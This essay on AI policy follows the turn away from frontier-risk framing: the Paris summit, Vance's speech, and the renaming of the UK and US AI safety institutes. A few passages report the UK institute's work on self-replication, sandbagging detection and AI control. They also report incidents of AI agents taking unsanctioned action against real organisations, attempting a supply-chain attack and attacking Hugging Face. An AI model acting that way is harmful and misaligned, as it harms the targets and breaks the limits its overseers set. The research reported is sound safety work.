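Macron chose Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI, to organise the summit. Her team divided the work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, safety belonged to the trust track under Guillaume Poupard, who was also responsible for cybersecurity, manipulated information, ethics and discrimination. His track was to take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments and address "serious risks" from malicious use. The French plan therefore covered misuse, but the press kit does not mention AI systems escaping human control. Shortly before the summit, Bouverot said there was currently no evidence of that risk.

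France also invited many more people. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts the 100 people from 30 countries at Bletchley with more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in Paris. India co-chaired, and more than 700 people took part in the working groups. The wider attendance alone probably shifted the agenda away from frontier risk, because most of the new participants came from countries that do not build frontier models. Their governments had more reason to fear being left without the technology. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said much the same on stage: "the biggest risk could be missing out". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) treated his remark as typical of the event.

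The hosts were open about wanting investment. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records Bouverot telling French deputies on 5 February that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Five days later Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, announced €109 billion of private investment in France, much of it for data centres. He said this matched recent American announcements, relative to the size of the two countries. The largest of these announcements was Stargate, a $500 billion project Trump had presented in January. Macron's main selling point was France's surplus of nuclear electricity, and he parodied Trump's oil-drilling slogan with "plug, baby, plug". He promised to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt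 Notre-Dame after its fire.

The next day Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion European plan. According to CSIS, companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission would add the rest. France also launched a foundation for public interest AI, which the chairman of the deputies' committee put at €2.5 billion over five years. A separate coalition on AI's environmental effects began with 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

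Macron told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. But in his investment speech he promised to simplify European rules and bring them into line with the rest of the world, and the protections he named there were for copyright, human creativity and children.

### Had France ever accepted the frontier-risk framing?

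France signed the Bletchley Declaration and both the leaders' and the ministers' texts at Seoul, so it had formally accepted that frontier models might do catastrophic harm and escape human oversight. Its conduct suggests it gave those signatures little weight. Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that France had signed declarations about grave threats from AI while playing down the same threats. It had almost blocked the EU's AI Act while trying to weaken new restrictions on powerful models.

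Pouget's best evidence is the report of France's national AI commission, which Bouverot co-chaired before she became the summit's envoy. The commission largely dismissed frontier risk as hype. It also suggested a motive for the hype, since talk of extreme danger could justify barriers to entry and leave AI in the hands of the companies that already dominated it, most of them American. One of its examples was Biden's planned rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies, which it saw as a way to slow foreign AI development, spy on competitors and strengthen American dominance.

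A government with that view would want a different summit from Britain's. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018 and wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China. France also had a company to protect. Mistral, which publishes some of its models for anyone to use, was among the few European developers that could compete with American ones. In his July 2024 article, published before Trump's re-election, Pouget expected France to prioritize openness and innovation over frontier risk.

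The Paris summit is mainly evidence of a change of host, since French officials did not give up in 2025 a belief they had held in 2023. It fits the replacement explanation better than faded attention or revision, although the host changed because it was France's turn, not because of an election.

The change of host does not explain why the other governments went along. Ministers from 27 countries had described severe risks in detail at Seoul, and 21 of those countries are on the first list of signatories to the Paris statement. Bouverot maintained that France was reflecting a change in the global conversation, not causing it. Those 21 governments' readiness to sign gives her claim some support, as does Seoul's decision to add innovation and inclusivity. But a government can sign a text that omits a risk without denying the risk, and a diplomat who wanted good relations with France and India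 had no strong reason to hold out for a paragraph on bioweapons. Frontier risk was not important enough to these governments to make them refuse, and they had given no indication in 2023 that it was.

### Who signed and who refused

The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries on 11 February. The first official list has 58 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names 57. The BBC reported 60 countries, and CSIS later counted 61 "countries and regional blocs". A few private organisations also signed, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

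China signed at Paris, as it had at Bletchley but not at Seoul. CSIS calls the Paris text the most inclusive of the summit series. Bletchley had 29 signatories, while at Seoul 11 signed the leaders' declaration and 28 signed the ministers' statement. The Paris text had broad support, but it was easy to sign because it committed governments to very little.

The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration, for what seem to have been nearly opposite reasons. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vance told the other leaders that policies for growth should come before safety.

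Britain complained that the statement said too little about danger. A government spokesperson agreed with much of the text but said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". The complaint is accurate, since the Paris statement does not discuss national security and its opening note limits it to civil uses of AI. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, gave the same reason in almost the same words in a July 2025 letter to a fellow peer, and added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

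Many observers suspected that Britain had refused to sign the declaration because of Washington. Downing Street denied it, saying "this isn't about the US". But the refusal came as Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately because it wanted to stay on good terms with his administration. UKAI, a British trade body, welcomed the decision partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell which parts of the declaration the government disagreed with.

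The public record does not show which motive was stronger. Even if British officials wanted an excuse, they could have objected to the text's environmental aims or to the burden on business. They instead asked for more on the threat that AI poses to security, which suggests they still believed in the danger, at least from misuse. But they did not object to the omission of loss of control, or of the thresholds that Britain had helped to promise at Seoul.

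### What became of the Seoul promises

Governments let the threshold project lapse at Paris. Ministers had hoped to bring proposals to the summit, but its statement contains neither proposals nor a new date for them. The companies' commitments fared better, although the hosts gave them little attention. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, criticises the official programme for including no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in time for Paris. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* adds that companies and other participants presented the frameworks at events they had hastily organised in hotels around the city. CSIS also found that none of the firms presented its framework at the summit and that they showed off new products instead.

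Assessments of how well the companies had kept their promise varied with the standard used. CSIS wrote that many had complied. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported eight days after the summit that most of the 16 had not fully kept the promise, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories. Of the other six, Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 published frameworks in December 2025, including those of Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16.

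Those numbers measure only whether a document exists. Even so, several of the frameworks appeared just before the summit. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford praised new ones from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and asked what had happened to Mistral's. Mistral, France's leading AI company, had ignored the Seoul deadline, and Axios reported that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was among the speakers urging faster development.

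British officials, meanwhile, kept the scheme going. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that they added more organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. By METR's count, four had joined by the end of the year. The change was small, but a Labour government was quietly continuing a Conservative initiative in which the summit's hosts had no interest.

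### The reception of the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments had asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI, and Bengio led the work. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, where ministers looked forward to the final one before Paris. The International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, with contributions from about 100 experts and the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. It followed the model of the assessments that governments use in climate negotiations.

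The report's contributors broadly agreed that the AI of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, and they disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was in the next several years. Bouverot's remark that there was no evidence of the risk today was therefore closer to the report than her critics allowed. But she treated the present lack of evidence as a reason to leave the subject off the agenda, whereas the experts' disagreement about the near future was a reason to discuss it.

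The French organisers' press kit described scientific consensus on AI as a public good that Bletchley had set in motion, but at the summit they put the report in a side event. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says that it ended up "quite literally" in a back room while company executives took the main stage, and RUSI gives the same account. RUSI also noted that banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The Paris statement does not mention the report, though its signatories reaffirmed their support for a new UN scientific panel on AI.

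Bengio spoke at many of the roughly 100 side events, some of which dealt with loss of control. CSIS concluded that motivated people had continued to discuss safety, but far from the centre of the summit. Governments had funded an authoritative report on frontier risk and then did not discuss it at the first meeting where it was available. This fits France's earlier scepticism. For the other sponsors, it suggests low priority more than rejection, because nobody at the summit seems to have argued that the report's findings were wrong.

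### Verdicts on Paris, and the move to India

People concerned with frontier risk strongly criticised the summit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign the statement. RUSI's analysts thought the organisers had "excised" the discussion of risk, not just given it less priority. They added that speakers had also said little about AI's current harms, although France had justified the new agenda as a way to deal with them.

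Others welcomed the change in framing. eTrade for all published an assessment that called the summit a success because it brought clarity to the debate and a better balance between kinds of risk. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* goes further and tries to explain the 2023 turn. It argues that policymakers were embarrassed to endorse what they regarded as science-fiction fears but did not dare to dismiss them, so they adopted "AI safety" as a term vague enough to cover almost anything.

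If that were right, the 2023 turn would have rested on very little conviction. Harris's speech in London, with its broad definition of AI safety, gives this explanation some support, but the Seoul ministers' statement counts against it. Politicians who wanted a vague phrase to hide behind had no need to write a paragraph about AI systems that deceive their overseers and copy themselves. The explanation may fit some governments better than others. France is a good candidate, because it signed that paragraph and then left its subject off the agenda.

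The summits continued, although some European officials had told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for no more. India, the co-chair in Paris, hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Only the Bletchley summit had "safety" in its title. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* summarises Macron's speech in New Delhi, which covered digital sovereignty, India's 500,000 engineers, a joint institute for AI in health and tools for translating between languages. He asked other countries to cooperate on protecting children online and said that the future of AI belongs to those who combine innovation with responsibility. He had also stressed European independence and the protection of children in Paris, so the keynote is good evidence that the French position had stayed the same, but little evidence of anyone else's.

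## JD Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance spoke to leaders for fifteen and a half minutes on the second day of the Paris summit, during his first foreign trip since taking office (The Washington Times, 2025). Fifteen months earlier, his predecessor, Kamala Harris, had told an audience in London that AI-enabled weapons could endanger humanity's existence. Vance began by saying that his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than "AI safety", the theme of the first summit (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025).

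### What Vance announced

He then listed four points:

1. American AI will remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States will be the partner of choice for other countries and businesses.
2. "Excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it is taking off.
3. AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the administration will not let American AI become a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
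4. The administration will keep AI's growth "pro-worker", so that it creates jobs in the United States.

His other well-known line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", came about halfway through the speech. He had just complained that too many of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, and he said power plants and chip factories would win that future. Nicholas Welch of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, had already quoted him in 2024 blaming Europe's weakness on deindustrialisation and green energy policy. Vance was therefore attacking European energy policy as much as AI safety, and he used "safety" to mean what countries do instead of building.

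### Claims about rules and claims about danger

Most of Vance's objections to regulation were about the burden of rules or who writes them, and those objections could all be correct even if frontier models were very dangerous.

Vance argued that rules would stifle a young industry. He said AI could bring a new industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, but only if regulation did not deter people from taking risks. He credited America's "open regulatory environment" for its lead, and expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion that companies would spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States. Biden's order had been in force for the fifteen months up to Trump's inauguration, so it can't have done much to drive investors away, though it also required little of them. Someone who takes frontier risk seriously could accept everything Vance said about the harm regulation does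 and still want rules, because they judged the danger to be greater. Vance did not compare the two, because he gave no estimate of the danger.

Vance's complaint about European law had little to do with frontier AI. He named the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which he said burdened small firms so heavily that some blocked European users. He did not name the EU's AI Act, which includes rules for the most powerful models. He also warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That is a trade dispute, and Washington would probably have pursued it whatever officials believed about AI.

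On censorship, Vance recalled image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He objected to developers building a social agenda into their products. Trump had made a similar complaint in Iowa in 2023. The complaint relates to the broad meaning of "AI safety" that Harris had promoted in London.

The only danger Vance denied outright in the speech was job loss, which is not a frontier risk. He said AI "will never replace human beings" and would make them more productive. He softened this claim in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, which City Journal reported approvingly. He accepted that new technology "does cause job disruptions" but said it more often helps workers than replaces them.

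Vance came closest to a verdict on frontier risk near the start, when he said that conferences on new technology tend to be "too risk averse" and that AI called for precisely the opposite. He would probably not have said this if he thought a catastrophe was likely. But he was judging how much caution AI warrants, and he gave no reasons for that judgement. He never mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

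### Dangerous in the wrong hands

Vance spoke at length about one kind of danger, the misuse of AI by hostile governments. He said they had used it to rewrite history, watch their citizens and censor speech, and that some had stolen the technology to strengthen their military intelligence and spread propaganda abroad. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and keep adversaries from acquiring "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He told the other governments that partnering with such regimes meant chaining themselves to "an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his examples were subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment.

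Vance accepted that advanced AI could threaten people, but he located the danger in who possesses it. This is only a narrow part of frontier risk, and it leaves out the non-state actors who had worried the ministers at Seoul. Vance's remedy, export controls, works against rival states but can't stop a criminal from using an American model inside the United States. The ministers' concern calls for testing the model itself.

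Vance closed with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools for liberty in the right ones, and went on to list AI among things people might think of as dangerous. Holding back from AI, he said, would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

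Read literally, the sentence sets a priority, which fits the competition-first explanation better than revision. If Vance had decided that the dangers were imaginary, he would have had no reason to include it. It is still weak evidence, because the reassurance was easy to give and he didn't say which concerns he meant to keep.

### The argument about incumbents

Vance told the leaders that the companies demanding regulation most aggressively were very often the ones that already led the market. When one of them asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.

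Vance had made the same argument in almost the same terms seven months earlier, at a Senate hearing on privacy and AI on 11 July 2024 (*Senate Hearing 118-732*). He said that the heads of large technology companies would come and talk about "the terrible safety dangers" of AI and urge Congress to regulate quickly. He feared that a law passed "under duress" from those companies would serve them and not the consumer.

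The witness he was questioning, Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group for small software businesses, agreed. Reed later gave the example of a federal agency to license large language models, which some people wanted. He expected that the companies able to obtain a licence would "just happen" to be worth trillions of dollars. The reasoning is that compliance costs much the same whatever a company's size, so tests that a giant would barely notice could use up a start-up's whole budget. Senator Eric Schmitt, another Republican, made the same case that day and accused the Biden administration of an "unholy alliance" with big technology companies. The argument was therefore common among Republicans on the committee before Vance joined Trump's ticket.

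Vance's argument about protecting small developers is reasonable against licensing but weak against the American rule that Trump had just revoked. Biden's reporting duty applied only to the few companies above its computing threshold, so the "startups and the grad students" whom Vance promised in Paris to protect had nothing to report. He could answer that training gets cheaper and officials can move thresholds, so a duty that applies to large companies today may reach smaller firms later, but that is a reason to monitor the threshold rather than revoke the rule.

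Vance's argument about regulatory capture concerns the motives of incumbents, but a company may stand to gain from a rule and still be right about the danger. Finding out whether it is right requires testing the models, and nothing Vance said about incumbents is a reason not to test them.

### Vance's views before he took office

Vance told the 2024 hearing that he worried about "a number of issues" as AI developed, but he described only one, that more believable chatbots would help predators reach children online. He didn't mention weapons or loss of control there either. He also liked letting the states experiment before Congress imposed a national system, since some would do something smart and others something "very stupid".

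VentureBeat (2024) reported that technology enthusiasts were celebrating Vance's remarks and attributing to him the line "The solution is open source", which the outlet could not verify. Neither the Senate's record of his questions nor the transcript from Tech Policy Press contains it, but he did hold roughly that view. The journalist Robert Wright (2024), in *J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs’ Populist*, wrote that Vance supported unrestricted development of open-source models, which anyone can copy and run. Wright pointed out that Vance wanted light rules so that America could beat China, yet Chinese developers were copying the open models. He also found it odd that Vance wanted to rein in Big Tech while leaving AI largely unregulated.

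Vance did not mention open-source models in Paris. By then China was promoting open-source AI as a way to spread the benefits worldwide, according to the Associated Press story in Dayton Daily News, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Praise for open-source models would have been hard to reconcile with a promise to keep American AI out of adversaries' hands. He may also have run out of time.

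Trump had sounded more worried about AI than his running mate, JD Vance. *Who Has JD Vance’s Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, notes that Trump called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" in February 2024, and describes Vance as one of the Senate's strongest believers in AI without restraints. GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* quotes an analyst who saw Vance as fundamentally opposed to centralised power and expected few policies that would actually curb the technology.

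As a senator, Vance had already made the argument about incumbents and expressed his dislike of early national rules, and his remarks from that time do not endorse frontier-risk framing. The Paris speech was therefore not a reversal. His case is a clear example of replacement, in which a vice president who had long held one view succeeded Harris, who had held, or at least expressed, another. It is weak evidence of how firmly anyone held their views in 2023.

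### Reactions to the speech

The speech "made waves" with European officials and technology leaders, according to Deseret News (2025). *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, treated it as a rebuke to Europe and a sign of a widening three-way rift over AI. Another AP report, published in The Journal, contrasted Vance's remarks with the rest of the summit, which had focused on protecting democracies from disinformation and promoting AI in the public interest.

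The French hosts wanted public-interest AI and some rules, while Vance wanted growth and few rules, but both agendas left out frontier risk. Neither side argued for pre-release testing. Someone who heard only Vance's opening line might have assumed that the audience was defending the Bletchley agenda.

American supporters of light regulation welcomed the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the day of the speech, called it a "full-throated rejection" of European regulation based on precaution. Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) gave a similar but less enthusiastic reading, saying that Vance had put innovation above both regulation and international accords.

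Some of the doubts came from Vance's own side. After Paris, a reporter suggested that his remarks exposed a tension between the technology enthusiasts and the populists in Trump's coalition. Vance responded on 18 March at a Washington conference on technology and industry. He called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said the worry was well-intentioned but mistaken, according to The Washington Times (2025). More than a year later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views would become policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on workers.

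### What Vance was saying in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind backed him. Vance told reporters that frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). On the All-In podcast, however, he accepted that Amodei was sincere and that the appeal was "not about regulatory capture", but he still opposed it. He said developers who thought they were building Frankenstein should stop, or else give other companies the tools to defend themselves (Times of Oman, *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). His opposition to new rules had evidently never depended on the companies' motives alone. In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense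 is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), the Salon writer Alex Galbraith dismissed the Frankenstein remarks as a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. On 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology companies, Vance went further than he had in Paris both in dismissing AI's dangers and in acknowledging them. He said a "Skynet" that seized nuclear weapons, as in the *Terminator* films, was "just not gonna happen", but that frontier models were already remarkably good at helping hackers, which he called their most obvious harmful use so far. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) adds that he wanted to rely first on competition and product liability law and write further rules only if those failed, though he granted that careful regulation "can actually make us safer". As a senator, he had similarly wanted to draw on the states'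 experience before Congress wrote a national rule.

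## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

Three days after Vance spoke in Paris, the British government took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI Safety Institute. The American government did the same with its own institute less than four months later. The British government kept almost all of its institute's work, while the American government gave its institute a new list of tasks, so the two decisions look more like a single retreat than they were.

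### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. In an earlier statement to Axios (2025), he called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress" and said the government was therefore concentrating on its most serious risks. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists these risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It adds that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

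Bias was part of the institute's original remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that Sunak's ministers presented to Parliament, lists four priorities for testing: abilities that criminals or terrorists could use, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. Harm to society includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination, along with privacy and effects on democracy. The paper also suggests that the institute might build tools to search training data for bias. Freedom of speech isn't among the four priorities, so Kyle was ruling out work the institute hadn't been asked to do. He may have had the Trump administration in mind, since Trump and Vance had both linked AI regulation with censorship.

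Ten days after Munich, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, that his department would continue to address bias through other schemes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. The government had therefore moved the subject to another part of the same department. This is a smaller change than the press release suggests, but it still matters because the officials who run a challenge fund do not get to examine a company's model before its release.

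Kyle gave the institute more work on crime and defence. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, initially on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science and technology laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle told Onwurah that he had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) credited American companies with leading the way on security risks and added that the government had to scrutinise every model, whatever its country of origin. He was probably thinking of Chinese developers. Open models had been within the institute's scope since 2023, at least formally.

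The press release also covers a deal with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, on using AI in public services and science. A different government team, the Sovereign AI unit, had arranged it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the release that his company would keep working with the institute on evaluations. Ministers announced this commercial partnership together with the change to the testing body, which made it easy to suspect that the government was getting closer to a company it was supposed to examine.

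Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but the press release does not mention loss of control, and all the dangers it lists come from people misusing AI. In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, which the Paris organisers had put in a side event two weeks earlier, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves". He added that the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks and must not ignore them. He used almost the same words in the written statement.

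Kyle thus left loss of control out of the text meant for journalists and included it in texts meant for Parliament, which far fewer people read. He would have had no reason to do that if he had cared about the idea only while it attracted attention. His civil servants may have drafted the passage, but in that case it is evidence of what the department believed. Kyle also told Onwurah that the abilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising over the previous 18 months, so his reason for renaming the institute was evidently not that he thought the danger had shrunk.

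### The institute's work before and after

One can check Kyle's promise against the institute's own record.

| Measure | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | £100 million to start the taskforce (2023) | £66 million a year (2026) |
| Technical staff | More than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 (2026) |
| Models tested since it was founded | 16 (November 2024) | More than 30 (December 2025) |
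| Blog posts in the twelve months either side | 23 | 33 |
| Posts mainly about loss of control or autonomous AI | 2 | 8 |

The funding figures are hard to compare because the original £100 million was a starting sum, while the £66 million on the AI Security Institute's page about its organisation is an annual budget. At that rate, the institute would spend the original sum in about eighteen months. The same page lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. The institute was already growing quickly in 2024, so it cannot have hired all of its additional staff after February 2025. Even so, public bodies do not triple their technical staff through inertia, so the growth is better evidence of official belief than the institute's survival is.

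*Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) reported 16 evaluations by November 2024. Thirteen months later, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) put the total at more than 30 and described it as more testing than ever before, but the institute seems to have tested about as many models in its second year as in its first. Adam Beaumont, the director by then, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His background fits the new name, but he reported on much the same range of tests as his predecessor.

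The last two rows of the table come from a rough count of the titles and summaries on the AI Security Institute's blog. The blog shows only what the institute chose to publish, and staff keep some results secret, but it does show that they kept working on loss of control. On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after Munich, they published their approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". In the following months they released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself without help, and tried ten ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. They also studied AI control, which covers methods of overseeing a model that might be working against its users. Part of the growth in this work would have happened under any name, because developers were turning chatbots into agents that act on their own, which gave the institute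 more to test.

The government paid for outside research of the same kind. Applications for a fund for AI security research opened on 5 March 2025, according to DSIT (2025), Kyle's department. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was still using the word "safety" after it had been dropped from the institute's name. In Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, he calls alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) and human oversight two key open questions "in technical AI safety". A separate scheme, the Alignment Project, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, when its funding from the institute and its partners reached £27 million.

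The institute had published very little on bias when Kyle removed it from the remit. None of the 23 blog posts from the year before Munich is mainly about bias or discrimination, and the tests the institute described in May 2024 covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, agents and safeguards. Bias hardly appears on the blog after the renaming either. Some of the broader work on society continued under the new name. Staff studied whether chatbots misinform voters, and published an experiment in *Science*, with over 76,000 participants, on how AI persuades people.

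In 2026 the institute had to deal with loss of control in its own work. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute disclosed the incident and then investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on. In December 2026, almost two years after Kyle removed "safety" from its name, the institute published a major report on the possibility that people will lose sight of what AI agents are doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) states that "alignment is not solved" and that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

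The institute also moved closer to the prime minister. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, disbanded the technology department. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports a minister's assurance that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, was given a seat at the cabinet table. Peers worried that the reorganisation would slow the institute, and one estimated that any such change takes twelve months, or about three generations of frontier models.

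### Labour's missing bill

The renaming did coincide with one large change concerning the institute's legal powers. Labour had yet to produce the binding rules it had promised. In November 2024 Ilott, then the director, and Leung, the chief technology officer, wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a "statutory footing", meaning that Parliament would define its role in law. They called this a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. Three months later Kyle did not mention this plan in the press release, the letter or the written statement.

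Ministers then avoided questions in Parliament about giving the institute regulatory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records two such exchanges. Asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should deal with most systems at the point of use. Under that approach, a medical regulator might check an AI tool for diagnosing patients while nobody regulates the company that trained the underlying model. When a peer asked in October about binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd described the institute's research into the most serious emerging risks, including "risks from autonomous systems".

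Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development, and noted in 2025 that the government had still not acted on its promise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. It said ministers had instead put AI measures into other legislation, such as powers to let businesses test new products in controlled conditions.

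The subject came back after AI agents started breaking into real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

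Four days later, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, instead of introducing the frontier AI bill that Labour had once promised. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) said the amendments were meant to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks and to cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that ministers had tabled a clause giving them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

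Ministers had yet to turn any of this into law when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The MPs praised the institute as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to access models, require incident reports or halt a model's deployment. Muncaster reported that the Trump administration had for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest models, and that the British institute had only recently resumed testing them. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) wrote that the institute kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developers while treading "a delicate path" as demands for regulation grew.

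The British record up to the summer of 2026 looks most like a decision to put competition first. Ministers dropped the duties that companies would have disliked and kept the testing, which companies had agreed to. They had private access to test results throughout, and by 2025 the institute was publishing evidence about self-replication and hidden abilities, but none of this led to a bill. Ministers acted only after newspapers reported damage done by AI agents. Press attention could explain the change, but so could the evidence from these incidents that the danger had reached real organisations, or the arrival of a new prime minister by then. The timing alone cannot show which mattered most.

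### From AISI to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and saying that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

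It is unclear which standards Lutnick meant. The institute had no power to restrict developers, who had given it access to their models voluntarily. The only legal duty on frontier developers, Biden's reporting rule, belonged to another part of the Commerce Department, and Trump had already revoked it. Lutnick also complained that officials had used national security as a cover, then made national security the main ground for CAISI's testing. His complaint makes more sense as a rejection of the broad meaning Harris had given "AI safety" in London.

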